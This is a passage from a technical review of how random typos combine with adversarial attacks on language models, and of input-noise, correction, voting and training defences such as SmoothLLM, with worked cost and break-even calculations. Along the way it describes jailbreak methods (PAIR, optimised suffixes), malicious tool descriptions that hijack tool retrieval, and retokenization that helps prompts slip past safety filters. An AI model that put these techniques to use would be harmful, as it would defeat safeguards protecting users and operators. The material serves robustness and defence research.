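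One of these attacks was meant to make a speech model transcribe users badly, which is closer to lowering output quality than most of the evidence on noisy attacks. In a digital test without the random alterations, random noise caused word changes equal to 21% of the normal transcript's word count. Optimised noise of similar size caused 28%, so optimising the noise added 7 percentage points at this noise level.

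The method takes more computation for text. An attacker who scores each candidate on 20 noisy versions can test only 10 candidates with 200 queries. Random character changes also interrupt the gradients that make some searches efficient, although an attacker who only compares scores doesn't need gradients. After the search, the experimenter should test the chosen edit on new typos, because it may be overfitted to the 20 versions used to find it.

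Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) compare fixed and newly built attacks in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. They protected the open model Vicuna with SmoothLLM, a defence that gives a model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. With 15% of characters altered, the defended model refused 72% of a fixed set of PAIR prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended model. When PAIR instead searched for prompts against the defended model, it refused 56%, compared with 28% without the defence. The apparent benefit of noise was therefore 72 percentage points against the fixed prompts but 28 against the new ones. Part of that difference arises because the fixed set contained only prompts that had already succeeded, so their success rate could only stay the same or fall.

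### The closest tests of answer quality

Two experiments on text classifiers used an attack that lowers accuracy and came close to filling all four cells of the table. In both, the random changes were part of a proposed defence and were unlike ordinary typos.

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) used TextFooler to attack 1,000 news items that a small neural network had classified correctly. They then replaced random words in both the clean and attacked versions with an "unknown" marker. With 40% of words masked, accuracy stayed above 90% on the clean items, and half of the attacked items regained their correct label. If all the attacked items had been misclassified before masking, the four scores are 100% (clean), just over 90% (masked), 0% (attacked) and 50% (both). The interaction is then a little under +60 points,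 which means that masking greatly weakened the attack.

Ji and colleagues reran their attacks on the masked system instead of masking finished attacks. They tested Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on classifying film reviews (SST-2) and news items (AG News). For each text, they combined the model's answers to many masked copies. The attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, make small spelling changes or replace words. The last column shows the additive interaction score calculated from the study's accuracies.

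| Task and attack | Clean | Masked | Attacked | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DeepWordBug | 89.0% | 84.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | +5.5 points |
| Reviews, TextBugger | 89.0% | 84.0% | 45.0% | 48.0% | +8.0 points |
| News, DeepWordBug | 85.0% | 82.0% | 58.5% | 58.0% | +2.5 points |
| News, TextBugger | 85.0% | 82.0% | 50.5% | 53.0% | +5.5 points |

The cancellation nearly disappears when the attacker can respond to the noise. The two studies used different models and attacks, and the vote in the second should have reduced the harm from masking, so timing may not explain the whole gap between their results. Wang, Xiong and He also found a case where knowing about the noise barely helped the attacker. They replaced words with random synonyms in 25 copies of each text and combined the results. The system's accuracy was 86.0% when TextFooler designed its attack against the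 plain classifier and 85.0% when it designed the attack against the whole system. They suggest that the randomness misled the search. A more patient attacker could reduce this effect by repeating queries.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for ordinary typos and a quality-lowering attack on a current language model, although the parts of such a study already exist. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* provides the four-condition design for ordinary changes, and Chan and colleagues provide a matched random control. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) describes random punctuation as one kind of noise in maths problems and typos that a search has aimed at important words as another.

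A suitable test would use about 2,000 maths problems with checkable answers and leave their numbers unchanged. It would apply keyboard typos at three strengths, from a light rate that barely affects accuracy to one that clearly lowers it. It would include two attacks, an optimised prefix and a distractor, because typos are likely to affect them differently. For each attack, there should be three versions with the same query budget:

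| Version | What the attacker searches on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Built before the typos | The clean prompt | Whether a finished attack survives typos |
| Built after the typos | The exact prompt with its typos | How vulnerable the model is once the typos are there |
| Built for typos in general | Many random sets of typos, with new ones for the final test | What an attacker can do who expects typos but can't see them |

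Each attack also needs a matched random control, such as a random prefix with the same number of tokens or a neutral sentence of the same length. The attacks should leave roughly half of the model's correct answers intact, so that accuracy can still fall measurably if small input changes strengthen the attack.

With four levels of typos (including none), this makes 34 conditions, since attacks built before and after the typos are identical when there are none. Three runs of each would require about 200,000 replies per model, in addition to the searches. Adding more kinds of noise would quickly make the test unmanageable. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) needed 1,296 combinations to cover four kinds of ordinary change at six levels each. Repeating the main comparison with new sets of typos would be more useful than adding more kinds of noise.

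The repeated runs should include the attacked prompts without typos. Some searches will have succeeded only because the model failed by chance, and without this check the experimenter would credit the typos when the model later answers correctly. The test should include both current commercial models and open ones, since only open models allow searches with gradients. If a model's reasoning can be switched off, the model should be tested both with and without it.

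### What each result would mean

In the hypothetical example used to introduce the four conditions, the model scores 80% on clean prompts, 76% with typos and 60% under attack, which predicts 56% for both if the effects add. The results for attacks built before and after the typos could then fall into these patterns:

| Built before the typos | Built after the typos | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
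| 56% | 56% | The effects add |
| 45% | 45% | The typos amplify the attack |
| 66% | 66% | The typos cancel part of the attack, even when the attacker can see them |
| 66% | 56% | The typos break the finished attack but give no protection against a new one |
| 56% | 45% | The finished attack adds to the typos, and an informed attacker can exploit them further |

Real scores won't match these exactly, so a claim that the effects add needs a confidence interval for the interaction that is narrow and includes zero. The attack and the typos may cause errors on some of the same questions, which could explain a score of up to 60%. A higher score shows that the typos restored more right answers than they destroyed.

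The random control shows whether an interaction comes from the attacker's choice of prefix. Suppose the model scores 77% with a random prefix and 73% with the same prefix plus typos. The interaction between the random prefix and the typos is then zero (73 − 76 − 77 + 80). If the model scores 50% with the attack and typos together, their interaction is −6 points (50 − 76 − 60 + 80), and all 6 points are specific to the chosen prefix. If the random prefix also had an interaction of −6, any extra text would have had the same effect.

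Whether typos strengthen or weaken an attack may also depend on how many there are. A few typos would probably leave an optimised prefix mostly working while reducing the model's margin, which would tend to strengthen the attack. Many typos are more likely to break the prefix, which would tend to weaken the attack. Typos should do much less damage to a distractor, so the same typo rate could strengthen a distractor attack and weaken a prefix attack.

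## Testing defences that alter the input or compare several answers

If random typos can make an attack fail, a developer can add them on purpose. Some defences do this and then compare the model's answers to several noisy copies of a prompt. Others correct or reword the prompt before the model answers. Both kinds of defence also change prompts that nobody has attacked, so they can cause wrong answers as well as prevent them.

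### When a defence is worth its cost

A fair test scores the same questions under all four conditions, first without the defence and then with it. In this invented example, the first row repeats the hypothetical model that scores 80% on clean prompts:

| Per cent correct | Clean | Typos | Attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 80 | 76 | 60 | 56 |
| With the defence | 76 | 70 | 75 | 68 |

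The defence recovers 15 of the 20 points lost to the attack, but it can still reduce the total number of correct answers when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts contain the attack, the defence restores 15 correct answers on those prompts and loses 396 on the 9,900 clean ones.

Let s₀ and s_A be the scores on clean and attacked prompts without the defence, d₀ and d_A the scores with it, and r the share of prompts that contain an attack. The defence raises overall accuracy if

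$$r\,(d_A - s_A) > (1-r)(s_0 - d_0), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > \frac{s_0-d_0}{(s_0-d_0)+(d_A-s_A)}$$

Here the break-even rate is 4/(4 + 15), or 21% of all prompts. If every prompt also contains typos, the defence loses 6 points and gains 12, so the break-even rate rises to 33%. A test without typos would therefore overstate the defence's benefit for people who often make them.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a wrong answer caused by an attack does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain is multiplied by 50 and the break-even rate on clean prompts falls to 0.5%. The same defence would then be worthwhile if 1% of prompts contained attacks.

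Researchers should also report how many extra model calls a defence makes and how much delay it adds. They should compare a defence that makes ten calls with a vote over ten ordinary calls, because voting alone can raise accuracy. They should also test the defence against an adaptive attack, which searches for edits that work against the defended system.

Ji and colleagues reran attacks on film-review and news tasks against a defence that takes a vote over masked copies of each text. Their scores allow us to calculate break-even rates, the share of texts that must be attacked before the defence improves the overall score. The rates are 55%, 63% and 91% for three of the four pairs of task and attack. In the fourth, the defended system scored lower on both attacked and clean texts, so the defence would not help at any attack rate.

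### How SmoothLLM works and what it costs

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each, at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Use a checker to mark each answer as forbidden content or not.
4. Take a majority vote of these marks.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The defence can insert characters into each copy of the prompt, replace scattered characters or replace one block of characters. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, Robey and colleagues reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. PAIR, which rewrites requests persuasively, still succeeded 47% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 82% without the defence. These figures measure only whether the model produced forbidden content.

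They measured answer quality on clean prompts alone. These are Llama 2's scores, in per cent, on PIQA and on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test:

| Defence | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 33.8 |
| 2% scattered replacements, 20 copies | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| 5% scattered replacements, 2 copies | 55.1 | 24.8 |
| 5% scattered replacements, 20 copies | 64.3 | 24.8 |
| 5% replaced as a block, 20 copies | 70.3 | 25.6 |

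OpenBookQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Noise of 5% removed almost all of the model's score above that level, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores as particularly close. On PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, replacing a scattered 5% of characters removed nearly half of the model's above-chance score, even with 20 copies.

The defence makes N calls for every prompt, but these need not take N times as long, because a graphics processor can handle copies in parallel. Llama 2 took 3.3 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.4 with ten. A service that charges by the token would still charge for all ten. Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker needs far more queries, about 256,000 for one suffix. But the defender has to make the extra calls on every prompt from every user, including those that aren't attacks.

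Their adaptive attack was no stronger than the ordinary one. Gradients can't pass through random character edits, so they searched for attacks against a stand-in that altered tokens instead, then tried those attacks on the real defence. The result shows only that this search failed, and PAIR, which needs no gradients, succeeded more often when Ji and colleagues ran it against the defended model.

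### Why voting works better for short answers

Suppose a model answers several noisy copies of a yes-or-no question, with an independent 70% chance of getting each one right. A majority vote over 11 copies is then right 92% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right 25% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when the model can still answer most of the noisy copies correctly, but lowers it when the noise makes most answers wrong.

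Ten replies to a request for a letter will all differ, so none can win a majority. SmoothLLM avoids this by voting on whether the replies contain forbidden content, then returning one of them. The model wrote that letter from a single noisy prompt, and the other nine calls don't improve it.

Performance drops sharply in tests of longer answers. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, ran SmoothLLM on Vicuna with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of characters replaced. Vicuna lost about half of its score on IFEval and more than half on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares replies with those of a reference model.

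Robey and colleagues tried a variant that uses the noisy copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt. Without an attack, it matched the undefended model's scores on IFEval. As they describe it, the variant returns the answer to the original prompt if even one copy produces a harmless reply, which would let the attack succeed. But they report that optimised suffixes succeeded at most 2% of the time, so the description probably omits a step.

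When an attack aims to make answers wrong, the defence also lacks a program to check the answers being voted on. A program can often recognise forbidden content, but to recognise a wrong answer it would usually have to solve the problem itself. The defence can compare final answers to a maths problem, but this works only if the attack succeeds on a minority of the copies.

### Adding noise to typos

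SmoothLLM adds more errors to prompts that already have typos. If 10% of words are misspelled and the defence then replaces 5% of characters, about 30% of five-letter words contain an error. In tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy started to fall at about 12%. The defence alone can take a prompt past that point, even without the user's typos.

Voting also affects the two kinds of error differently. The defence adds noise in different places in each copy, so a number damaged in one copy may be intact in most others. But if the user typed 84 instead of 48, every copy starts with the same wrong number, and the majority answer will be for the wrong problem.

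With heavy noise, the model may stop answering the prompt. When Robey and colleagues altered 20% of characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Their checker counted these replies as successful attacks because they contained no standard refusal phrases. A test of answer quality would also count these replies as failures.

### SmoothLLM in tool selection

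Some assistants choose among thousands of external tools, such as a service that checks email addresses. A retriever compares the user's request with each tool's description and passes the closest matches to the model. In *From Allies to Adversaries*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added malicious tools with descriptions optimised to match users' requests.

When the assistant used GPT-4o mini, SmoothLLM with 5% of characters replaced reduced the share of requests that retrieved a malicious tool from 99.21% to 41.71%. The model still called the tool 96% of the time once it was retrieved, so the defence worked mainly by disrupting retrieval. With Llama 3 8B, the defence also reduced how often the model called a retrieved malicious tool, from 83% to 60%.

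The noise also made legitimate tools harder to retrieve. Wang and colleagues don't say by how much, so the break-even rate is unknown. The loss may be substantial. Tao and colleagues fitted curves for sentence-similarity models, which do a similar job to the retriever, and on those curves replacing 5% of characters leaves only about 65% to 75% of the clean score. Wang and colleagues also warn that repeated calls are expensive, because prompts that describe many tools are long.

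### Correcting the prompt

Correction removes noise from the input instead of adding it. The simplest method is a spellchecker that replaces each unknown word with a common dictionary word that differs by a few letters. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested one on misspelled questions given to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of arithmetic problems but fell from 89.2% to 86.4% on another. A spellchecker that ignores context can replace a misspelled word with the wrong real word, which hides the error from the model.

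Their own method has two stages, each guided by an instruction that GPT-4o wrote. In the first, the model corrects each new question, following an instruction based on pairs of altered and original questions. In the second, it answers the corrected question, following an instruction written to suit the task.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle columns are averages over six sets of maths problems. The last two columns are averages for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on AQUA, one of those sets.

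| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo, uncorrected | GPT-3.5 Turbo, corrected | Later models, uncorrected | Later models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | not reported | 82.8 | not reported |
| Misspellings | 77.5 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Similar-looking characters | 76.0 | 82.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Reordered words | 78.4 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 84.4 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
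| Distractor | 58.9 | 74.0 | 77.4 | 79.9 |

Mu and colleagues call these changes adversarial, but GPT-4o wrote them without searching for ones that made the tested model fail. The results therefore apply to small input changes and to distractors that were not selected for causing failures. The later models gained little, and each was tested on 254 questions, so chance could explain much of their improvement.

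With reordered or sound-alike words, the later models scored higher after correction than they did on the original questions without correction. Reversing the word changes can't easily explain that, so the second instruction may be a better prompt, which would help on clean questions too. Because the first row lacks scores for clean questions with the defence, the effect of correction can't be separated from that of a better prompt, and a break-even rate can't be calculated.

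GPT-4o also wrote a different correction instruction for each kind of change. For distractors, the instruction was to remove details that didn't affect the calculation. Developers wouldn't know which change to expect in a deployed system, and a model following this instruction could delete something important from a clean question. Mu and colleagues did not test typos and a distractor together.

Correcting misspellings and answering the question worked better as separate calls. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did both in one reply, its accuracy on one set of misspelled questions was 83.7%, compared with 89.2% with no correction. Separate calls add delay because the second can't start until the first has finished.

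Mu and colleagues report that their method used 1.74 to 3.00 times as many tokens as asking the question directly. This includes the tokens used to write the instructions, which is done once and was spread over only 254 questions. Without those tokens, the ratio calculated from their token counts is 0.95 to 1.93.

### Repairing or rewording an attacked instruction

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested correction against actual attacks in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. They searched for edits to an instruction that lowered accuracy on three classification tasks, then had the model repair the instruction using a few examples. They also tested a form of paraphrase defence, sampling several rewrites of the attacked instruction, answering each question with each rewrite and taking the most common label.

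The table shows the performance drop rate, averaged over Llama 3 8B and the older Flan-T5 Large.

| Defence | Character attack | Word attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One repair | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Up to five repairs | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Vote over several rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Replacing improbable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

One repair method removed nearly four-fifths of the damage from character edits but only a quarter of that from word replacements. The model can use misspellings to find what to fix, but there are none when an attack changes "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion".

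Replacing improbable words made both attacks more harmful. This defence masks the words that make the instruction least predictable and fills the gaps with more likely ones. The replacements aren't necessarily accurate, so the instruction may lose words that define the task.

Agrawal and colleagues found that the methods barely changed clean instructions and so had a negligible effect on accuracy. The repair calls also add little overhead, since an operator can repair an instruction once and reuse it for thousands of questions. Voting over rewrites still requires several answers to each question. The study covers only short-label answers and reports no adaptive attack on the defended system.

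A paraphrase defence has a language model reword the user's whole prompt before the main model answers. A meaningless suffix is unlikely to survive rewording unchanged, but a misleading hint may well survive. The rewording model also receives the attack, so it needs protection too, as Hase and colleagues point out for defences that rely on a second model.

The paraphrase results in *Brittlebench* give a rough idea of how much a defence that rewords prompts would lower scores on clean prompts. Most models lost less than 1.2 points, but GPT-5 lost 4.6 to 5.7. If a defence lowers scores by 5 points on clean prompts and raises them by 10 on attacked ones, the gains offset the losses only when at least a third of all prompts contain an attack.

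### Adding noise to the embedding vectors

After tokenization, Hase and colleagues make ten copies of the vectors that represent the user's tokens and add different random noise to each. The model predicts the next token of the reply from each copy. The software appends the most common prediction to all ten copies and repeats the process. Voting on one token at a time produces a single reply, which avoids SmoothLLM's problem with long answers.

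After 20 tokens, the model drops the noisy copies and finishes the reply from the original prompt. Not counting the work of reading the prompt, a 400-token reply therefore takes 580 token calculations instead of the 4,000 needed for ten full replies. The defence requires access to the model's vectors, so a customer of a closed commercial model can't add it.

Their results for Vicuna, in per cent, used noise that changed the length of each vector but kept its line of direction:

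| Defence | Suffix attack success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval, clean | IFEval, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24.0 |
| Embedding noise, strength 0.4 | not reported | 50.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
| Embedding noise, strength 0.8 | 9 | not reported | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Embedding noise, strength 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

Embedding noise reduced performance less than SmoothLLM did, but the size of the loss depended on the task. At a noise strength of 0.8, the model lost 6% of its AlpacaEval score and a third of its IFEval score, perhaps because IFEval gives no credit for a reply that misses one instruction. The comparison puts SmoothLLM at a disadvantage because it was tested only at its default setting of replacing 10% of characters. Robey and colleagues consider the loss manageable only up to 5%.

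The attacks came from a fixed public collection, and Hase and colleagues measured whether they produced forbidden content. The 20-token limit suits that goal, since a reply that opens with a refusal usually stays a refusal. It seems poorly suited to maths problems, where the decisive step may come hundreds of tokens later, after the model has returned to the original prompt with any distractor intact.

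### Splitting the same text differently

A defence can vary the input without changing its text by splitting it into different tokens. A tokenizer normally turns "probable" into one token, but the model can also receive it as "prob" and "able". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave models several such splits of the same prompt and collected an answer to each. Splitting a prompt differently can't change a number in it from 48 to 84, and it might break an optimised string that depends on exact tokens.

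They did not test it as a defence. Different splits sometimes hurt performance on easy problems and sometimes led to solutions that ordinary sampling missed. Their score counts a problem as solved if at least one answer is right, which is much easier than winning a vote. If each of ten independent answers has a 20% chance of being right, at least one will be right 89% of the time, but right answers will rarely form a majority.

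The score is useful for programming problems, where tests can identify a working program. For most other questions, the user would still have to work out which answer was right. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unusual splits helped prompts get past safety filters, so the method might create a new weakness while fixing another.

### What a smoothing guarantee covers

Some smoothing defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The simplest case is a classifier with two labels that votes over copies in which most words are hidden. Suppose a text has L words, each copy shows h of them at random, and an attacker replaces d words. The share of copies that hide every replaced word is

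$$\binom{L-d}{h} \Big/ \binom{L}{h}$$

Those copies are the same as before the attack, so the model's answers to them can't change. If the winning label originally had a share p of the votes, it must still win as long as

$$p - \left[1 - \binom{L-d}{h} \Big/ \binom{L}{h}\right] > \frac{1}{2}$$

If each vote is based on two visible words out of 20, and 70% of votes are "positive", replacing one word can change at most 10% of the votes. Replacing two can change up to 19.5%, which leaves "positive" with at least 50.5%. Replacing three can change up to 28.4%, which could remove that majority, so the guarantee no longer holds.

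The guarantee depends on hiding most of the words. If each copy showed ten of the 20 words, one replaced word would appear in half of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would guarantee nothing. But two words out of 20 often aren't enough to convey what the text means. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) addresses this by having the model guess the hidden words before it classifies a sentence as positive or negative. These guesses can make the sentence easier to classify.

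The calculation assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding any, so it doesn't cover distractors. An operator also has to estimate p from a sample of copies, and Robey and colleagues note that such defences can need hundreds or thousands of queries per input. The defence guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it was wrong.

SmoothLLM's guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack itself, which is that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that success declines gradually instead, so they allow a probability ε that the attack survives. If X is the number of suffix characters that the defence changes, each copy stops the attack with a probability α of at least (1 − ε) Pr(X ≥ k). The vote succeeds if no more than half of the N copies let the attack through. With u as the number that do, the probability of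 this is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor} \binom{N}{u}(1-\alpha)^{u}\,\alpha^{N-u}$$

In the worked example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, the defence changes 24 characters, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. With these values, α is at least 0.93, and a vote over ten copies should stop the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

That figure depends on every suffix having the same small chance of surviving in each copy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many suffixes, which could hide large differences between them. If 5% of suffixes survive almost any change and the rest always fail, the average is the same, but the vote can stop no more than 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Even if all the assumptions hold, the result guarantees only that the reply won't contain forbidden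 content, so a useless reply would also satisfy it.

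## Testing defences that train the model or let it reason longer

Repairing a prompt, or taking a vote over the model's answers to several copies of it, leaves the model as fragile as before. Developers can instead train the model on altered prompts until it answers them correctly, or let it reason for longer without changing its weights. Training takes computing time in advance and may lower accuracy on clean prompts, while longer reasoning adds time to every prompt.

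### Training against random changes or against a search

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on clean examples. To train on altered inputs, developers take a question x with correct answer y, generate a changed version t(x) that still has the same answer, and train the model to give y for that version too. If they draw the changes at random from a set T, they are looking for the model f that minimises

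$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),\,y)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is an average and L is the loss. Adversarial training replaces the average over changes with the worst change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),\,y)\Big]$$

Suppose one typo in a hundred makes the model fail on some question. Training on random typos would include that one about once in a hundred samples, while adversarial training searches for it every time. Once the model learns to handle it, the search has to run again to find another weakness, so adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a deeper problem. Developers have to choose which input changes to train against before they know what attackers will try, which the paper compares to "whack-a-mole".

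Some methods add a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs for an input x and its changed version t(x). The model must still be trained on the correct answer, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions incurs no penalty.

### Training on a fixed stock of changes

Agrawal and colleagues, whose tests of repair without training are in the previous section, also trained their two models on 2,882 pairs of clean and altered texts. One method teaches the model to turn an altered instruction back into the clean one before it answers. Another, representation alignment, trains the model to produce nearly the same internal vectors for an altered instruction as for the clean one.

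| Defence | Accuracy, clean instruction | Drop rate, character attack | Drop rate, word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Repair without training, up to five rounds | 80.0% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repair with training, up to five rounds | 79.1% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Representation alignment | 79.8% | 5.3% | 11.3% |

Training made repair much better against replaced words but slightly worse against misspellings. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered instructions by one point. If the two attacks are equally common, accuracy under attack would be about 70% with no defence, 74% with untrained repair and 75% with trained repair. Trained repair therefore beats untrained repair overall only if attackers alter more than about half of all instructions. These estimates are rough because they apply average drop rates to average accuracies.

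In a longer output such as a summary, one wrong name or number can matter more than many harmless differences in wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, designed a training penalty for this. They feed the model a clean article and a changed version, split the reference summary into segments at punctuation marks, and compute an internal vector for each segment under both versions. After matching the segments, they measure how far each has drifted. With U segments and drifts d₁ to d_U, the penalty is

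$$\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_U}{U} \;+\; \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta d_1} + e^{\beta d_2} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}$$

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is large. For example, if four segments drift by 0.02 and one by 0.6, the average is only 0.14, but the second term is 0.60 when β is 10. Training therefore concentrates on the segment that changed most. Another penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

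They compared the segment method with SMART, an earlier method that penalises differences over the whole output. The table shows the drop rate in ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary. In each pair, the first figure is for the segment method and the second is for SMART.

| Model and articles | Typos and deleted words | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.6% / 1.8% |
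| BART, news (XSum) | 3.5% / 1.1% | 1.4% / 0.0% | 0.7% / 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, biomedical (PubMed) | 8.0% / 8.9% | 5.5% / 5.9% | 9.0% / 22.2% |
| T5, biomedical (PubMed) | 32.3% / 5.1% | 15.9% / 0.6% | not reported / 5.2% |

The segment method did better on paraphrases wherever both figures are available, but not consistently on typos or synonyms. With T5, typos and deleted words cut its score by about a third, and SMART's by a twentieth. Li and colleagues suggest that some of T5's losses may reflect acceptable rewording, since its summaries of the original and altered articles stayed close in meaning.

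Their main result is an average drop on CNN/DailyMail 81% smaller than SMART's. This average matches the figures for the three individual changes only if two of them slightly raised the score, offsetting part of the loss from the third. Averaging the sizes of the three effects gives a reduction of about 60%, though both methods lose less than 1% on that measure.

A low drop rate is also hard to interpret without the clean score, because a model that wrote the same summary for every article would have a drop rate of zero. Li and colleagues describe clean performance as competitive but give no clean ROUGE scores, and they don't include an ordinarily trained model for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much the training helped or whether it lowered clean performance.

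### Rewarding right answers among distractors

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program or judge marks them, and training makes the better ones more likely, so the model doesn't have to imitate a particular answer. *Lost in the Noise* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 datasets fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when questions came with distractors, which are irrelevant text that looks relevant. It then used reinforcement learning to train models to ignore distractors.

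The training data combine questions with distractors, helpful hints, both or neither. One version rewards only a correct final answer. The other adds a reward when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. This extra reward exists because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by luck while still being misled by the distractor. The table shows average scores with distractors that resemble the question.

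| Model | Untrained | Imitating model answers | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and for using the right information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Training the Qwen models to imitate written answers made them worse, which the paper attributes to their forgetting earlier skills. The extra reward improved the reinforcement learning results by about two points in each row. The larger gains for the two smaller models came mostly from rewarding correct answers.

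The scores are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down. Much of the DeepSeek model's fourfold improvement comes from one tool-use test, where its score rose from 0.8 to 7.2. That change alone would have raised its harmonic mean from 6.3 to about 17. Its ordinary average over the 11 datasets rose from about 27 to 42, which is a large gain but much less than fourfold.

The baselines are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, the paper gives untrained scores of 32.7 and 35.0, instead of 24.6 and 41.6, for what it describes as the same two Qwen models. Measured from 32.7, the smaller model barely improved. The paper reports that this model scored 55.5 after training when the distractors were random documents, but the 11 results behind that figure have a harmonic mean of 44.6. According to a chart in the paper, the trained models also did better on clean questions, so training for robustness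 doesn't seem to have reduced their ordinary accuracy.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, went further and trained the attacker together with the model. One model plays both parts, and each training question goes through three stages:

1. The model answers the clean question eight times.
2. In the role of adversary, it writes two misleading hints.
3. It answers the question eight more times with each hint.

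The model earns a reward for correct answers, with or without a hint. The adversary's reward is how much its hint lowers the model's success rate. If the model solves a question in six of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the adversary earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the model solves a question only once in eight attempts without the hint, the adversary can earn at most 0.125, so it gains little from questions that were already too hard for the model.

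Clean scores rose substantially. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of competition and other advanced maths problems. The middle column is for DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
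| Qwen3 30B | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

So training against an attacker need not lower clean accuracy. This may depend on the hints being plausible mathematical arguments, because a model that learns to reject a false argument is also practising mathematics. Training on random typos would probably not have the same benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to keep searching. They trained Qwen3 4B on hints written in advance by either the same model or the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, and recorded how often a batch of hints lowered the success rate by more than 5 points.

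| Source of the hints | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by the same model | 8.7% of steps | 3.9% |
| Fixed, by Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Written afresh by the evolving adversary | 18.4% | 20.4% |

The fixed hints lost most of their effect as the model learned to resist them, while the adversary kept finding new ones. Final accuracy was also highest with the evolving adversary. But the last row shows that new hints still lowered the model's success rate late in training, which a test using only the old hints would have missed.

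### Unseen changes and combinations

A trained model may have learned to handle the changes in its training data and nothing else. The four studies differ in how far their tests depart from that data:

| Study | New in the test | Changes applied together |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Tasks, but not attack methods | None |
| Li and colleagues | Articles from other collections, but not kinds of change | Typos and deleted words, never tested apart |
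| *Lost in the Noise* | Questions and distractor texts, but not kinds of distractor | None for the trained models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Author and style of the distractors, and some subjects | None |

Agrawal and colleagues included both test attacks in their training data, applied to different texts, so the advantage of trained over untrained repair might shrink against an unfamiliar attack. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on news articles lost 0.1% of its ROUGE-L score on biomedical articles with typos and deleted words, compared with 1.4% for SMART. This is evidence that robustness can carry over to new subject matter, but the typos and deletions were kinds of change the model had seen in training.

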